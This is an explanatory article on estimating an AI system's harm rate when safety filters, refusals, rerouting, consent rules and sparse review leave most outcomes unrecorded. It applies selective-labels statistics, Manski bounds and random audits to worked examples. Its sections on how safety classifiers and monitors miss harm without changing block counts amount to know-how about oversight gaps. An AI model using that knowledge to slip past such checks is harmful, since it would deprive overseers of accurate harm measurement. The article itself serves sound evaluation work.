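# Estimating an AI system's harm rate when only some of its outcomes are observed

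## What a deployed AI system leaves unrecorded

The harm rate of an AI system is the share of its conversations or actions that end in a given kind of harm, such as dangerous medical advice or the deletion of a customer's files. Developers estimate this rate from incomplete records of the system in use. A developer usually learns how a case turned out only if the system answered, no safety filter stopped the answer, and somebody later read, rated or reported the conversation. Statisticians and economists encountered the same difficulty in courts, banks and hospitals long before chatbots, and call it the selective labels problem. It is a type of sample selection problem, where the way cases enter the data depends on what the analyst wants to measure.

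The standard illustration is bail. A judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. The court can find out whether the defendant would turn up for the hearing and whether he would commit another crime before it only if the judge releases him. Judges try to release people who look safe, so the released defendants are not a random sample, and their reoffending rate may be far from the rate if every defendant were released.

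Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They wanted to compare algorithms with judges at predicting which defendants would fail to return to court, and the records gave them no outcome for anyone a judge had jailed. (Their way round it, a method called contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others.)

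A stricter AI system is easier to evaluate than a more lenient one, because refused or blocked actions leave no outcomes to record. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) illustrates this with a company that made very small loans. When a new AI system would have refused a loan that the human loan officer had made, the repayment data showed whether the borrower defaulted. When the AI system would have made a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment data. The same problem arises when adjusting a chatbot's safety filter. A developer can read delivered conversations to work out what a stricter filter would have prevented, but those conversations don't show what a looser filter would have let through.

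Selective labels also change what a model trained on the data estimates. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers choose which referrals to investigate. The data cover 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with over 800 variables for each, but they show whether the child went into out-of-home care within 730 days only for the referrals that workers chose to investigate. A model trained on those outcomes therefore estimates the probability of placement among investigated referrals, not among all referrals.

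### One conversation, filter by filter

Suppose a man pastes his blood test results into a chatbot and asks whether he can stop taking one of his medicines. The harm to count is a reply that leads someone to stop taking a medicine he needs. A conversation must pass through several filters before it can be counted in the developer's harm statistics. At each filter, it matters which conversations are lost and whether the developer knows the chance that a conversation gets through. If the developer knows that chance, it can weight the remaining conversations to account for the missing ones, just as a pollster who knows that villagers were half as likely as city people to get a call can count each villager twice.

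The man's question can be observed only if he uses the product, and in a version that the developer's analysts cover. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a public dataset on how people use ChatGPT, covers only the plans that individuals hold. It leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. If the man had asked through his employer's account, his question would be missing. When the analysts leave out a product, the developer knows that the chance of observing a conversation on it is zero. The log has no row at all for people who never signed up or who left for a competitor.

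A system's log contains only the questions people choose to ask, and people learn what the system will answer and phrase their questions accordingly. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for Claude users, tells people whose request triggered the safety checks that editing the message before retrying often helps. Some of the logged questions are therefore revised versions, and the log omits questions that people decided not to ask. No developer can estimate the probability that a person with a question will type it.

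Next, the model may decline to answer. The log then records the refusal but not the advice that a fuller answer would have contained. Refusal is one of the few filters whose probability a developer can measure afterwards. Chat models generate their words partly at random, so the developer can send the same question again a few hundred times and count how often the model refuses.

A different model may also take over the conversation. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, covering everything the model reads, including files and search results. A cybersecurity request that looks risky can go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and a request about virology or toxicology can go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. The chat then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one early trigger can keep the rest of a long conversation out of the stronger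 model's record.

Judges have intermediate options of this kind too. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, list four choices before a trial: release, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention. The record of a supervised defendant shows only how he behaved under supervision. Similarly, the record of a rerouted conversation shows the outcome of the weaker model's answer, and a developer who attributes that outcome to the stronger model will get both models' harm rates wrong. Records can also mix up different kinds of refusal. According to Anthropic's billing guide for developers, a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself both reach the customer's program with the label "refusal", and a second field gives the classifier's category. A firm that stores only the label can't tell which of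 the two filters acted.

A guard is any classifier, rule or person that can stop a response or action before it takes effect. The classifiers that reroute requests are guards, and so is an employee who must approve an AI agent's command before it runs. When a guard stops something, what would have followed goes unrecorded. If the guard is automated, the developer can rerun the classifier on any logged case and learn almost exactly how likely that case was to get through. D'Amour calls such systems backtestable, which human loan officers are not. But these probabilities are close to zero or one, because cases below the classifier's threshold go through and cases above it stop. Knowing that a case had no chance of getting through does not help estimate what it would have led to.

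The threshold also changes. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, including some it thought were very likely benign, and later retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this change cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic wanted to allow everyday uses such as interpreting lab results, so the man with the blood test would probably have got the weaker model before the update and Fable 5 after it. If Fable 5's recorded medical errors rose that month, the cause could be that it was answering more medical questions, not that the model had become worse.

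Whether anyone may study a chat depends partly on the user's consent. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, people on individual plans choose whether the company may train on their chats. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years and the chats of everyone else on those plans for 30 days. Business and API customers fall under different terms. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* adds that the company may also use a chat if its systems flag it for safety review, or if the user submits it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When people decline, their chats become usable mainly through flagging or rating, so the usable chats from this group are an especially skewed sample. The developer knows who declined but not how their conversations differ from everyone else's.

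A developer may treat consent to training and permission to measure separately, but users who opt out of training can also be left out of measurements. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations unless they opt out, and a methodology page for OpenAI's Signals data describes a sample that excludes everyone who has opted out. The sample also excludes users who give an age under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI has banned or deactivated. These exclusions are sensible for statistics on how people use ChatGPT, but leaving banned accounts out of a harm rate would remove some of the people most likely to have done harm.

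Someone must also look at a conversation before any harm in it is recorded. An automated check can flag a conversation, which sends it to review without stopping it, and the developer can know the chance of a flag as well as it can know the chance that a guard intervenes. Ratings, however, depend on users choosing to give them. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, note that explicit feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions and that dissatisfied users are more likely to give it. The chance of a rating thus depends on the quality that the rating is supposed to measure, and the developer does not know how strongly. If the developer picks conversations for review at random, it sets the chance of selection itself and can make that chance greater than zero for every conversation it holds.

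If a man stops taking his medicine after talking to a chatbot, a reviewer who reads the transcript won't see it. Economists study the same problem in medicine. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) includes among its examples health outcomes that researchers see only for patients who remain under follow-up. A chatbot user may never mention his health again because it is fine, or because he is in hospital and can't.

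*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for exchanges that distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It mostly rated the *potential* for distortion, because a chat often doesn't reveal what users value or do. Its evidence of actual harm includes users who sent a message Claude had drafted and later wrote that they regretted it. The developer cannot tell from the chats how many others regretted sending such a message but never said so.

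### What the records settle

Some notation makes the gap exact. Take one conversation as a case. Let H = 1 if the response or action caused, or would have caused, the harm in question, and H = 0 if not. Let S = 1 if the developer recorded the outcome of the case, and S = 0 if it did not. Let X stand for everything the developer has logged about every case, such as topic, product and classifier score. Then the harm rate splits into two parts:

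P(H=1) = P(H=1 | S=1) P(S=1) + P(H=1 | S=0) P(S=0)

The vertical bar means "among cases where". The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for any system. Three of the four terms on the right can be computed from the records: the harm rate among observed cases, the share of cases observed, and the share not observed. The remaining term, P(H=1 | S=0), is the harm rate among cases whose outcome nobody recorded, so it can't be computed from the records.

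Two hypothetical towns have identical court files. In each, a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those released reoffend. The share released, P(S=1), is therefore 0.7, and the reoffending rate among them, P(H=1 | S=1), is 10%. If the 300 jailed defendants had been released too, 30 of them would have reoffended in one town and 120 in the other, making the rate for all defendants 10% in the first town and 19% in the second. Because the files are identical, a researcher could not use them to tell which town has the higher rate.

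A quantity is *identified* if the stated assumptions and unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. In the two towns, the reoffending rate among released defendants is identified without any assumptions. An estimate from 700 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, which would shrink to about 0.2 points with 70,000 people. The rate among all defendants is not identified. A hundred times as many files would leave the towns just as hard to tell apart, because no file on a jailed defendant records whether that person would have reoffended if released.

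Liu, Molinari and Velez write the recorded outcome as the true outcome multiplied by an indicator of whether anyone observed it, so a zero can mean either "no harm" or "no record". Incident logs at AI companies can easily have the same ambiguity, since a conversation with no recorded incident may have gone well or may never have been checked. Economists have worked on such data since at least the 1970s, and what they can conclude depends on what they assume about how cases come to be observed. With no restriction on that process, Liu, Molinari and Velez generally get a range of values for the measures they study. If they assume that outcomes are missing at random, they get a single value.

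Outcomes are *missing at random* if, among cases with the same recorded features, being observed has no link with harm. In symbols, for every value x of the recorded features:

P(H=1 | S=1, X=x) = P(H=1 | S=0, X=x)

The name is misleading because the condition allows observation to be very uneven. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations about coding and 1,000 about health. Reviewers read a random 100 of the coding conversations and find 1 harmful. They read a random 500 of the health conversations and find 25 harmful. Pooling the samples gives 26 harmful out of 600, or 4.3%, which is too high because most of the conversations they read were about health, the riskier topic. Within each topic, however, the sample was random, so 1% is a fair estimate for coding and 5% for health. Since the two topics are equally common, the overall estimate is the average of the two rates, 3%.

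Morandi and Viswanathan state the same condition for user ratings, that within a topic, whether an interaction gets feedback is statistically independent of whether it was good. They call this assumption strong. Random selection guarantees it for conversations in the pool it draws from, but users don't choose at random which interactions to rate.

A *hidden cause* breaks it. This is an unrecorded factor that affects both whether a case is observed and whether it ends in harm. Keep the 1,000 health conversations, but let the outcomes come from users who return and say what happened. Of the 1,000 users, 200 are seriously ill, and the log has no field for that. Bad advice harms 40 of the 200 ill users and 10 of the other 800, so the true rate is 5%. Ill users seldom come back. The developer hears from 20 of them, of whom 4 came to harm, and from 480 of the others, of whom 6 did:

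| Health users | Conversations | Harmful | Outcomes recorded | Harmful among recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Not seriously ill | 800 | 10 | 480 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 10 |

The developer sees only the right-hand side of the bottom row, 10 harmful out of 500, and reports 2%. Among the 500 users it never heard from, the rate is 8%. Sorting by topic doesn't correct the estimate, because all of these users asked about health. If the log had recorded illness, the developer could have estimated 20% for the ill and 1.25% for the rest, weighted them by their numbers, and gotten the correct rate of 5%. So whether outcomes are missing at random depends on which factors are recorded in X.

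In D'Amour's lending case, the loan officers could act on impressions that never reached the database, which is how hidden causes enter human decisions. An automated guard acts only on its input, so if the developer stores everything the classifier read, the guard's decision depends on nothing outside X. That input can include more than the transcript. Anthropic mentions that its safeguards take account of "account trust signals", and an analyst who has the transcript but not those signals is missing part of the guard's input. Users decide whether to consent, leave a rating or return, and the hidden causes of those decisions could be almost anything.

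Even with no hidden causes, the missing-at-random calculation needs some observed cases at every value of X. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this requirement is rarely reasonable under selective labels. For example, a defendant facing a murder charge in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release, so there may be no released murder defendants to learn from. Similarly, there may be no observed outcomes for conversations above a guard's threshold.

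When experienced experts nearly always agree about cases whose outcomes are unrecorded, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' verdict as the missing outcome, reasoning that they are probably right. For an AI guard, that would mean counting every blocked response as harmful. This would have badly overcounted harm for Fable 5 at its launch, because Anthropic had deliberately made the guard block broadly and knew it was stopping many harmless questions.

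### Four quantities that people confuse

An AI system's "harm rate" can mean several different numbers, and the same log may contain enough data to calculate one but not another. These rates differ most clearly in how they count a response that a guard stopped.

| Quantity | What it measures | What a blocked response adds |
|---|---|---|
| As-deployed harm rate | Share of cases that end in harm with all guards and refusals in place | No harm: the response never took effect |
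| Unguarded harm rate | Share of cases that would end in harm if no guard stopped the response or action | Unknown |
| Harm rate of a model not yet released | Share of cases that would end in harm if the new model handled them | Unknown, because the new model has not replied |
| User dissatisfaction | Share of cases that leave the user unhappy | Perhaps an annoyed user |

A blocked response counts as observed and harmless (S = 1, H = 0) when estimating the as-deployed harm rate, but as unobserved (S = 0) when estimating the unguarded harm rate. The framework that D'Amour explains makes this distinction by giving each loan application two possible outcomes, one if the lender grants the loan and one if the lender refuses. The outcome under refusal is known by definition, but the outcome under approval can't be observed for a refused application because the loan was never made.

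Setting H to zero for blocked cases is a convention, and it leaves out any harm the block itself causes. A refused borrower goes without the money, and a man who gets no answer about his medicine may do something worse than follow mediocre advice. Counting those harms means defining H to include them, and then the outcome of a blocked conversation is unknown for the as-deployed rate too.

The choice between the two rates matters because a low as-deployed rate can reflect either a safe model or a guard that stops many harmful responses. For example, two hypothetical systems might both do harm in 0.1% of cases as deployed, but one has a guard that never stops anything harmful, while the other's guard stops harmful responses in a further 2% of cases. If someone bypasses both guards, the first system's rate stays at 0.1% and the second's rises to 2.1%. A developer needs the unguarded rate to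 decide whether to loosen a guard, and an outsider needs it to judge how much the system's safety depends on the guard.

Every outcome is missing for a model that has not been released. The developer has conversations with the old model, but the new one might have answered any of them differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimate misbehavior rates for new OpenAI models by having them reply to old ChatGPT conversations. These conversations come from users who allow such use, and they exclude enterprise and API traffic. The earlier filters on the old conversations therefore still apply, however the new model replies.

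User dissatisfaction, unlike the other quantities discussed here, is not a harm rate. Ratings are easy to collect, but a user can dislike a harmless reply, such as a correct refusal, and like a harmful one. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude.ai conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions got thumbs-up at higher rates than the baseline. Potential harm is weaker than proven harm, and people who rate are a selected group, so the result doesn't show how all users feel about harmful replies. It is still enough reason not to treat a low share of thumbs-down as a low harm rate. To estimate harm from ratings, a developer would have to infer how satisfied the users who didn't rate were, and how dissatisfaction relates to harm.

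### A week of traffic

In this invented example, an AI assistant has 1,000,000 conversations in a week. A guard blocks 20,000 of them, and the system delivers the other 980,000. An automated check flags 10,000 of the delivered conversations. Reviewers read all 10,000 and find that 2,000 are harmful. Nobody reads the other 970,000. Users rate 9,800 (1%) of the delivered conversations, and 2,940 of those ratings are thumbs-down.

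| | Conversations |
|---|---|
| All conversations in the week | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked by the guard | 20,000 |
| Delivered | 980,000 |
| Flagged, and all reviewed | 10,000 |
| Harmful among the reviewed | 2,000 |
| Delivered and never read | 970,000 |
| Rated by users | 9,800 |
| Thumbs-down among the rated | 2,940 |

The developer divides the 2,000 harmful conversations by the 980,000 delivered ones and records a harm rate of 0.20%. This calculation counts all 970,000 unread conversations as harmless, although the developer doesn't know how many of them ended in harm. It also leaves out any harm the 20,000 blocked responses would have caused.

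## Bounding the harm rate without guessing at the missing cases

The developer's figure of 0.20% is right only if none of the 970,000 unread conversations ended in harm. At the other extreme, every one of them did. In 1989 the economist Charles Manski proposed working out both extremes and reporting them as *bounds*, the lowest and highest values of a quantity that fit the data and the stated assumptions. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives them from the equation that splits the harm rate into an observed and an unobserved part. The one unknown term, P(H=1 | S=0), is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in 0 gives the lower bound, and putting in 1 gives the upper bound:

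P(H=1 | S=1) P(S=1) ≤ P(H=1) ≤ P(H=1 | S=1) P(S=1) + P(S=0)

The upper and lower bounds differ by P(S=0), the share of cases with no recorded outcome. In the bail example, 70 of the 1,000 defendants reoffended after release and 300 stayed in jail, so the rate for all defendants is between 7% and 37%. The rates in both towns, 10% and 19%, fall inside that range.

For the AI assistant, the lower bound is 2,000 harmful conversations out of 980,000 delivered, or 0.20%. The upper bound is 972,000 out of 980,000, or 99.2%. Reviewers read only 10,000 conversations that week, so the bounds exclude very few possible harm rates.

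The blocked conversations are a much smaller problem. To compare the as-deployed rate with the unguarded rate, the developer has to divide both by all 1,000,000 conversations. The as-deployed rate then lies between 0.20% and 97.2%, because the 20,000 blocked conversations count as harmless. Without the guard, all 20,000 might have been harmful, so the upper bound for the unguarded rate is 99.2%. Not knowing what the guard stopped adds at most 2 percentage points to the width of the range. If the developer learned that exactly 5,000 delivered conversations were harmful, the unguarded rate would be between 0.5% and 2.5%. The upper bound is five times the lower bound, which matters for a rare harm, but the range would still rule out an unguarded rate of 10%.

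So worst-case bounds are informative when few outcomes are hidden, but rule out very little when most are. The developer also has to know what share is hidden, and can't count people who stopped using the product if they don't appear in the data. Economists have a separate method, trimming bounds, for some cases of this kind.

### Why more logs don't help

Each week adds about 10,000 reviewed conversations and 970,000 unread ones, so the unread share stays at 99% and the bounds stay the same. Manski uses the term "statistical imprecision" for uncertainty that shrinks as a sample grows. The unread conversations cause an identification problem instead, which only better data or stronger assumptions can reduce.

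A *confidence interval* measures only statistical imprecision. If the developer treats its week as a sample from many similar weeks, the usual 95% interval around the 0.20% runs from 0.195% to 0.213%, and a hundred weeks of logs would make it ten times narrower. That interval is correct for the rate of harm that reviewers *found*, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as an interval for the true harm rate, which could be anywhere from about 0.20% to 99.2%. To express the uncertainty from both sampling and missing outcomes, the developer can compute the bounds, then lower the lower bound and raise the upper bound, each by its own margin of error.

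### Adding one assumption at a time

Epidemiologists faced nearly the same numbers early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) examines Illinois, New York and Italy on April 6, 2020, when between 0.5% and 1.7% of the population had taken a test. With no assumption about untested people, the bounds on the infection rate were more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places.

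Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This was easy to defend, because people generally needed symptoms or close contact with a known case to get a test. They also allowed for false negatives and required that the share of people ever infected not fall over time. The bounds on that share became 0.1% to 51.7% for Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% for New York and 0.3% to 51.0% for Italy.

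The developer can make the same assumption, which economists call monotonicity. Suppose the harm rate among unflagged conversations is no higher than the 20% rate among flagged ones. Then at most 194,000 of the 970,000 unread conversations are harmful. Reviewers found another 2,000, so the total is between 2,000 and 196,000 out of 980,000, which is a harm rate between 0.20% and 20%.

This assumption is weak, since it requires only that the automated check does no worse than picking conversations for review at random. It could still fail if the check was built for a different harm. A check that looks for violent language may flag plenty of crime fiction and pass a calm, friendly reply that tells a man to stop taking his heart medicine. The developer can test for this by running known harmful and known harmless conversations through the check. If it flags the harmless ones more often, the assumption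 is probably wrong. Complaints could hardly ever refute the assumption, because that would take more than 194,000 confirmed cases of harm in unflagged conversations.

A stronger assumption limits the ratio of the harm rate among unflagged conversations to the rate among flagged ones. If that ratio is between 1/500 and 1/50, the unflagged rate is between 0.04% and 0.4%. Between 388 and 3,880 of the unread conversations are then harmful, and the overall rate is between 0.24% and 0.60%.

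Few people have intuitions about whether 1/50 is a reasonable ratio. It helps to convert it into the check's recall, the share of all harmful delivered conversations that the check catches:

| Assumption about unread conversations | Their harm rate | Harm rate of all delivered conversations | Recall of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0.20% to 99.2% | 0.2% to 100% |
| No more harmful than flagged ones | 0% to 20% | 0.20% to 20% | 1% to 100% |
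| 1/500 to 1/50 of the flagged rate | 0.04% to 0.4% | 0.24% to 0.60% | 34% to 84% |

The ratio assumption therefore implies that the check catches between about a third and five-sixths of the harm. More than 3,880 confirmed complaints about unflagged conversations would contradict this. A test with planted examples might also contradict it. If the check caught only 10% of them, the 2,000 harmful conversations it found would imply about 20,000 in all, a rate of 2.0%. But the planted examples have to be as hard to spot as real harm. If they are more blatant, the test will overstate recall. Auditing a random sample of the unread conversations would replace the assumption with data.

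*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) limits how selective testing can be by bounding an odds ratio instead of a ratio of infection rates. The odds ratio is the odds that an infected person gets tested divided by the odds that an uninfected person does. For the AI assistant, the ratio assumption in the last row of the table corresponds to an odds ratio between about 62 and 625. At 62, the check flags 34% of harmful conversations and 0.8% of harmless ones. An engineer who knows the check can judge whether those rates are plausible without first guessing how common harm is.

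Stoye also found a problem in Manski and Molinari's calculation. They assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative test results were wrong. Combined with the monotonicity assumption, this keeps the upper bound on the infection rate at 40% or more, even if every test comes back negative. Stoye instead assumed that tests detect between 70% and 95% of infections, and got considerably lower upper bounds. A developer would have the same problem if it assumed that up to 5% of the conversations its reviewers pass as harmless are harmful. Under monotonicity, its upper bound could then never go below 5%, whatever the reviewers found.

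The intervals in the table don't account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers recognize between 70% and 95% of harmful conversations and never label a harmless one as harmful, the true harm rate among flagged conversations is between 21% and 29%, and the upper bound under monotonicity rises from 20% to about 29%.

Having language models read all 970,000 conversations would not by itself solve the problem of the missing cases. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies a panel of such graders whose errors may be related in any way. The panel's scores alone are consistent with any share of truly positive cases between 0 and 1, even assuming that the graders tend to give higher scores to true positives. The range narrows with outside calibration, meaning knowledge from another source of how the graders' scores relate to the truth.

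### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts with a conclusion and calculates how strong a hidden cause must be to overturn it. Suppose the developer claims that fewer than 1% of delivered conversations do harm. One percent is 9,800 conversations, and reviewers have found 2,000 harmful ones, so the claim is false if at least 7,800 of the unread conversations are harmful. That is 0.80% of the unread conversations, about 1/25 of the harm rate among flagged ones. The claim therefore holds if the check's recall, the share of harmful conversations it catches, is above about 20%. A critic can dispute the claim by giving reasons to think recall is lower.

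In the earlier example of 1,000 health users, the harm rate was 8% among the users who stayed silent, four times the 2% among those the developer heard from. The hidden cause, serious illness, made harm 16 times as likely and cut the chance of hearing from a user from 60% to 10%. An analyst who assumed that the silent users' rate was between one and two times the observed rate would have reported an overall rate of 2% to 3% and missed the true rate of 5%.

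Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, built a general framework for this kind of analysis. They restrict the gap in harm between unobserved and observed cases that have the same recorded features:

δ(x) = P(H=1 | S=0, X=x) − P(H=1 | S=1, X=x)

The analyst chooses a lowest and a highest allowed gap for each x. Setting both to zero amounts to assuming that outcomes are missing at random. Allowing every gap that is logically possible gives Manski's worst-case bounds. For any gap in between, the harm rate at x is the observed rate plus the unobserved share times the gap:

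P(H=1 | X=x) = P(H=1 | S=1, X=x) + P(S=0 | X=x) δ(x)

A simple way to set the limits is to assume that the harm rate among unobserved cases is at most Γ times the rate among observed cases with the same features, and at least some smaller multiple of it. Limits can also come from an instrument, a variable that affects whether a case is observed but is otherwise unrelated to its outcome.

Another option is to use a proxy, a substitute outcome that the analyst sees for every case. Lenders, for example, may know whether a rejected mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the proxy agrees with the true outcome as often among unobserved cases as among observed ones with the same features. This assumption can be badly wrong when harms are rare. Suppose human reviewers read only flagged conversations, and an automated grader agrees with them on 95% of those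 and marks 1% of the unread ones as harmful. Under the assumption, the grader is also wrong about 5% of the unread conversations. At most 1% can be false alarms, so it must have missed harm in at least 4%, and the harm rate among unread conversations must be between 4% and 6%. A more natural explanation is that the grader makes fewer mistakes on the unread conversations because nearly all of them are harmless.

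The framework also bounds measures of how well an algorithm predicts, including its mean squared error, precision, recall and false positive rate. Recall and the false positive rate are harder to bound because the missing outcomes affect both the numerator and the denominator. Recall, for example, is the number of harmful cases the algorithm catches divided by the total number of harmful cases, and both numbers must use the same assumption about the missing outcomes. Rambachan and colleagues find the largest and smallest possible values of these two measures by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under constraints.

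With hundreds of recorded features, nobody can tabulate a harm rate for every combination, so they estimate the bounds with machine learning:

1. They split the data at random and use one part to fit two models. One model predicts the chance that a case is observed, and the other predicts the harm rate among observed cases.
2. In the other part, they start from the predicted harm rate for each case. If the case was observed, they add the prediction's error divided by the estimated chance of observation. A case with a 10% chance of being observed has its error multiplied by ten, because it stands in for ten similar cases.
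3. They combine these corrected values with the chosen limits on the gap and average the result.

After the correction, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate. However, like the missing-at-random calculation, the method needs some observed cases of every kind. In the week of traffic, if the check's score is a feature, the models have no observed outcomes below the check's threshold to learn from. The simple bounds in the table don't have this requirement.

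Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The hidden causes include applicants' own choices, since someone with a better offer from another bank may turn the loan down. The researchers assumed that applicants without a loan were at least as likely to default as similar applicants with one, and at most Γ times as likely.

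With Γ = 1, a benchmark credit score had a mean squared error of 0.143. With Γ = 2, the error could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182. The score's measured ability to rank applicants was more sensitive to Γ. On the usual scale, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.637 with Γ = 1 and could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705 with Γ = 1.5.

The score also looked less accurate for poorer applicants, with a mean squared error of 0.169 below the median income and 0.136 above it. The bounds for the two groups began to overlap only at Γ = 1.69, so missing outcomes could explain the difference only if applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with them. We can't tell from the data whether they were, but a banker might be able to judge whether that is plausible.

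### Comparing two systems

Bounds can show which of two systems is better even when each one's error rate is known only within a wide range. Suppose two guards judge the same 1,000 conversations, and the developer knows the right answer for 600. Guard A gets 120 of those wrong and guard B gets 70 wrong. A's overall error rate is then between 12% and 52%, and B's is between 7% and 47%. Although these ranges overlap, B must be better if the guards disagree on only 30 of the other 400 conversations. They make the same mistakes on the remaining 370, so even if A is right about all 30, B makes 20 fewer errors overall.

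Liu and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to every possible alternative to an existing algorithm. An algorithm is on their *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no alternative improves fairness or accuracy for either of two groups without making another of these three measures worse. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by the gap between the rates at which the two groups receive a given decision.

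To test an existing algorithm without restricting how cases come to be observed, Liu and colleagues assume it was right about every missing case, which is the least favorable assumption for any alternative. If the existing algorithm still falls short of the frontier, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. They can also calculate the minimum improvement in accuracy it guarantees. The result requires some observed harmful outcomes and some observed harmless ones for almost every combination of features, so it doesn't cover conversations that a guard always blocks. They are still developing the procedure for running this test on a finite sample.

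### Are wide bounds any use?

In 1954, long before Manski's work, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested allowing for the worst case when some people don't answer a survey. By 1977 Cochran had become less keen on the idea because the resulting margins of error were too wide to be useful.

Manski replies that an analyst can narrow the range by assuming more, but stronger assumptions make the result less credible. He calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He thinks researchers whose defensible assumptions give a wide range should accept that they know less than they would like. People who disagree about the stronger assumptions can also still agree on some conclusions drawn from the weaker ones.

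Cochran's complaint is fair for the week of traffic, since nobody can set a policy on "0.20% to 99.2%". But that range gives a good reason to read some unflagged conversations, and a report of 0.20% would not have. Wide bounds can also correct a misleading statistic. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by April 6, 2020. Manski and Molinari's range for the infection rate was 51 percentage points wide, but it still showed that, under their assumptions about testing, at most 8.6% of all infected people had died.

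A developer can also make decisions using a range of possible harm rates. Manski favors the *minimax-regret* rule, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose a second safety check would prevent all harm but has drawbacks the developer considers as bad as a 1% harm rate. If the harm rate is between 0.20% and 20%, skipping the check could be up to 19 percentage points worse than adding it, while adding it could be at most 0.8 points worse than skipping it, so the developer should add it under this rule. If the ratio assumption holds and the rate is between 0.24% and 0.60%, skipping the check is better at every value in the range. The better choice changes at a harm rate of 1%, so the decision depends on whether the existing check catches at least a fifth of the harm.

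## Auditing a random sample of the conversations nobody reviewed

Whether the developer needs a second safety check depends on the recall of the first, which the developer can't determine from its existing records. Reviewers have read only the conversations that the check flagged, so it had already caught all 2,000 harmful conversations they found. Dividing the 2,000 caught by the 2,000 known gives a recall of 100%, but the result would be the same if the check had missed nearly all the harm.

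Epidemiologists call this *verification bias*. Doctors biopsy patients whose scans look suspicious, but usually send patients with clear scans home. The hospital learns about the scan's false alarms but few of the cancers it missed, so the scan looks more sensitive than it is.

Counting how often a guard blocks something has the same weakness. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that harm which slips past a safety classifier leaves the number of blocks unchanged. They tested three off-the-shelf classifiers on two public datasets and trained small models, called probes, to estimate from each classifier's internal state when its verdict was wrong. Reversing the verdicts that were probably wrong caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had let through. (An AI model applying a written policy decided what counted as unsafe.)

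### Drawing and weighting the sample

To measure what the check misses, people have to read some conversations that nothing flagged, and chance has to choose which ones. An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. List the eligible conversations. Anything missing from the list, such as a chat the user deleted, can't be drawn, so the result doesn't cover it.
2. Divide the list into groups by classifier score. Conversations that almost got a flag then sit in a different group from those the classifier scored as clearly harmless.
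3. Draw conversations at random from every group, with a probability fixed in advance for each group. The probabilities can differ, but none can be zero.
4. Have graders read the transcripts without seeing the scores. Mixing in some flagged conversations stops graders from assuming that everything in front of them is harmless.
5. Weight each conversation by one over its probability of being drawn.

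If πᵢ is the probability of drawing conversation i, and Hᵢ is 1 if that conversation is harmful and 0 if not, the estimated number of harmful conversations on the list is

Σ Hᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the conversations drawn.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. A harmful conversation with a 1% chance of being drawn adds 100 to the total if it is drawn and nothing if it isn't, so on average it adds exactly 1. This holds however subtle the harm is, because the draw depends only on the score and on chance. Within each group, outcomes are therefore missing at random.

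### The week of traffic after an audit

Suppose the developer draws 10,000 of the 970,000 unflagged conversations, all with the same probability, and reviewers find 12 harmful ones. Each conversation had a 1 in 97 chance of being drawn, so the check missed an estimated 12 × 97 = 1,164 harmful conversations. With the 2,000 it caught, the estimated total is 3,164.

| | Records alone | With the audit (95% interval) |
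|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations missed | 0 to 970,000 | 1,164 (about 600 to 2,030) |
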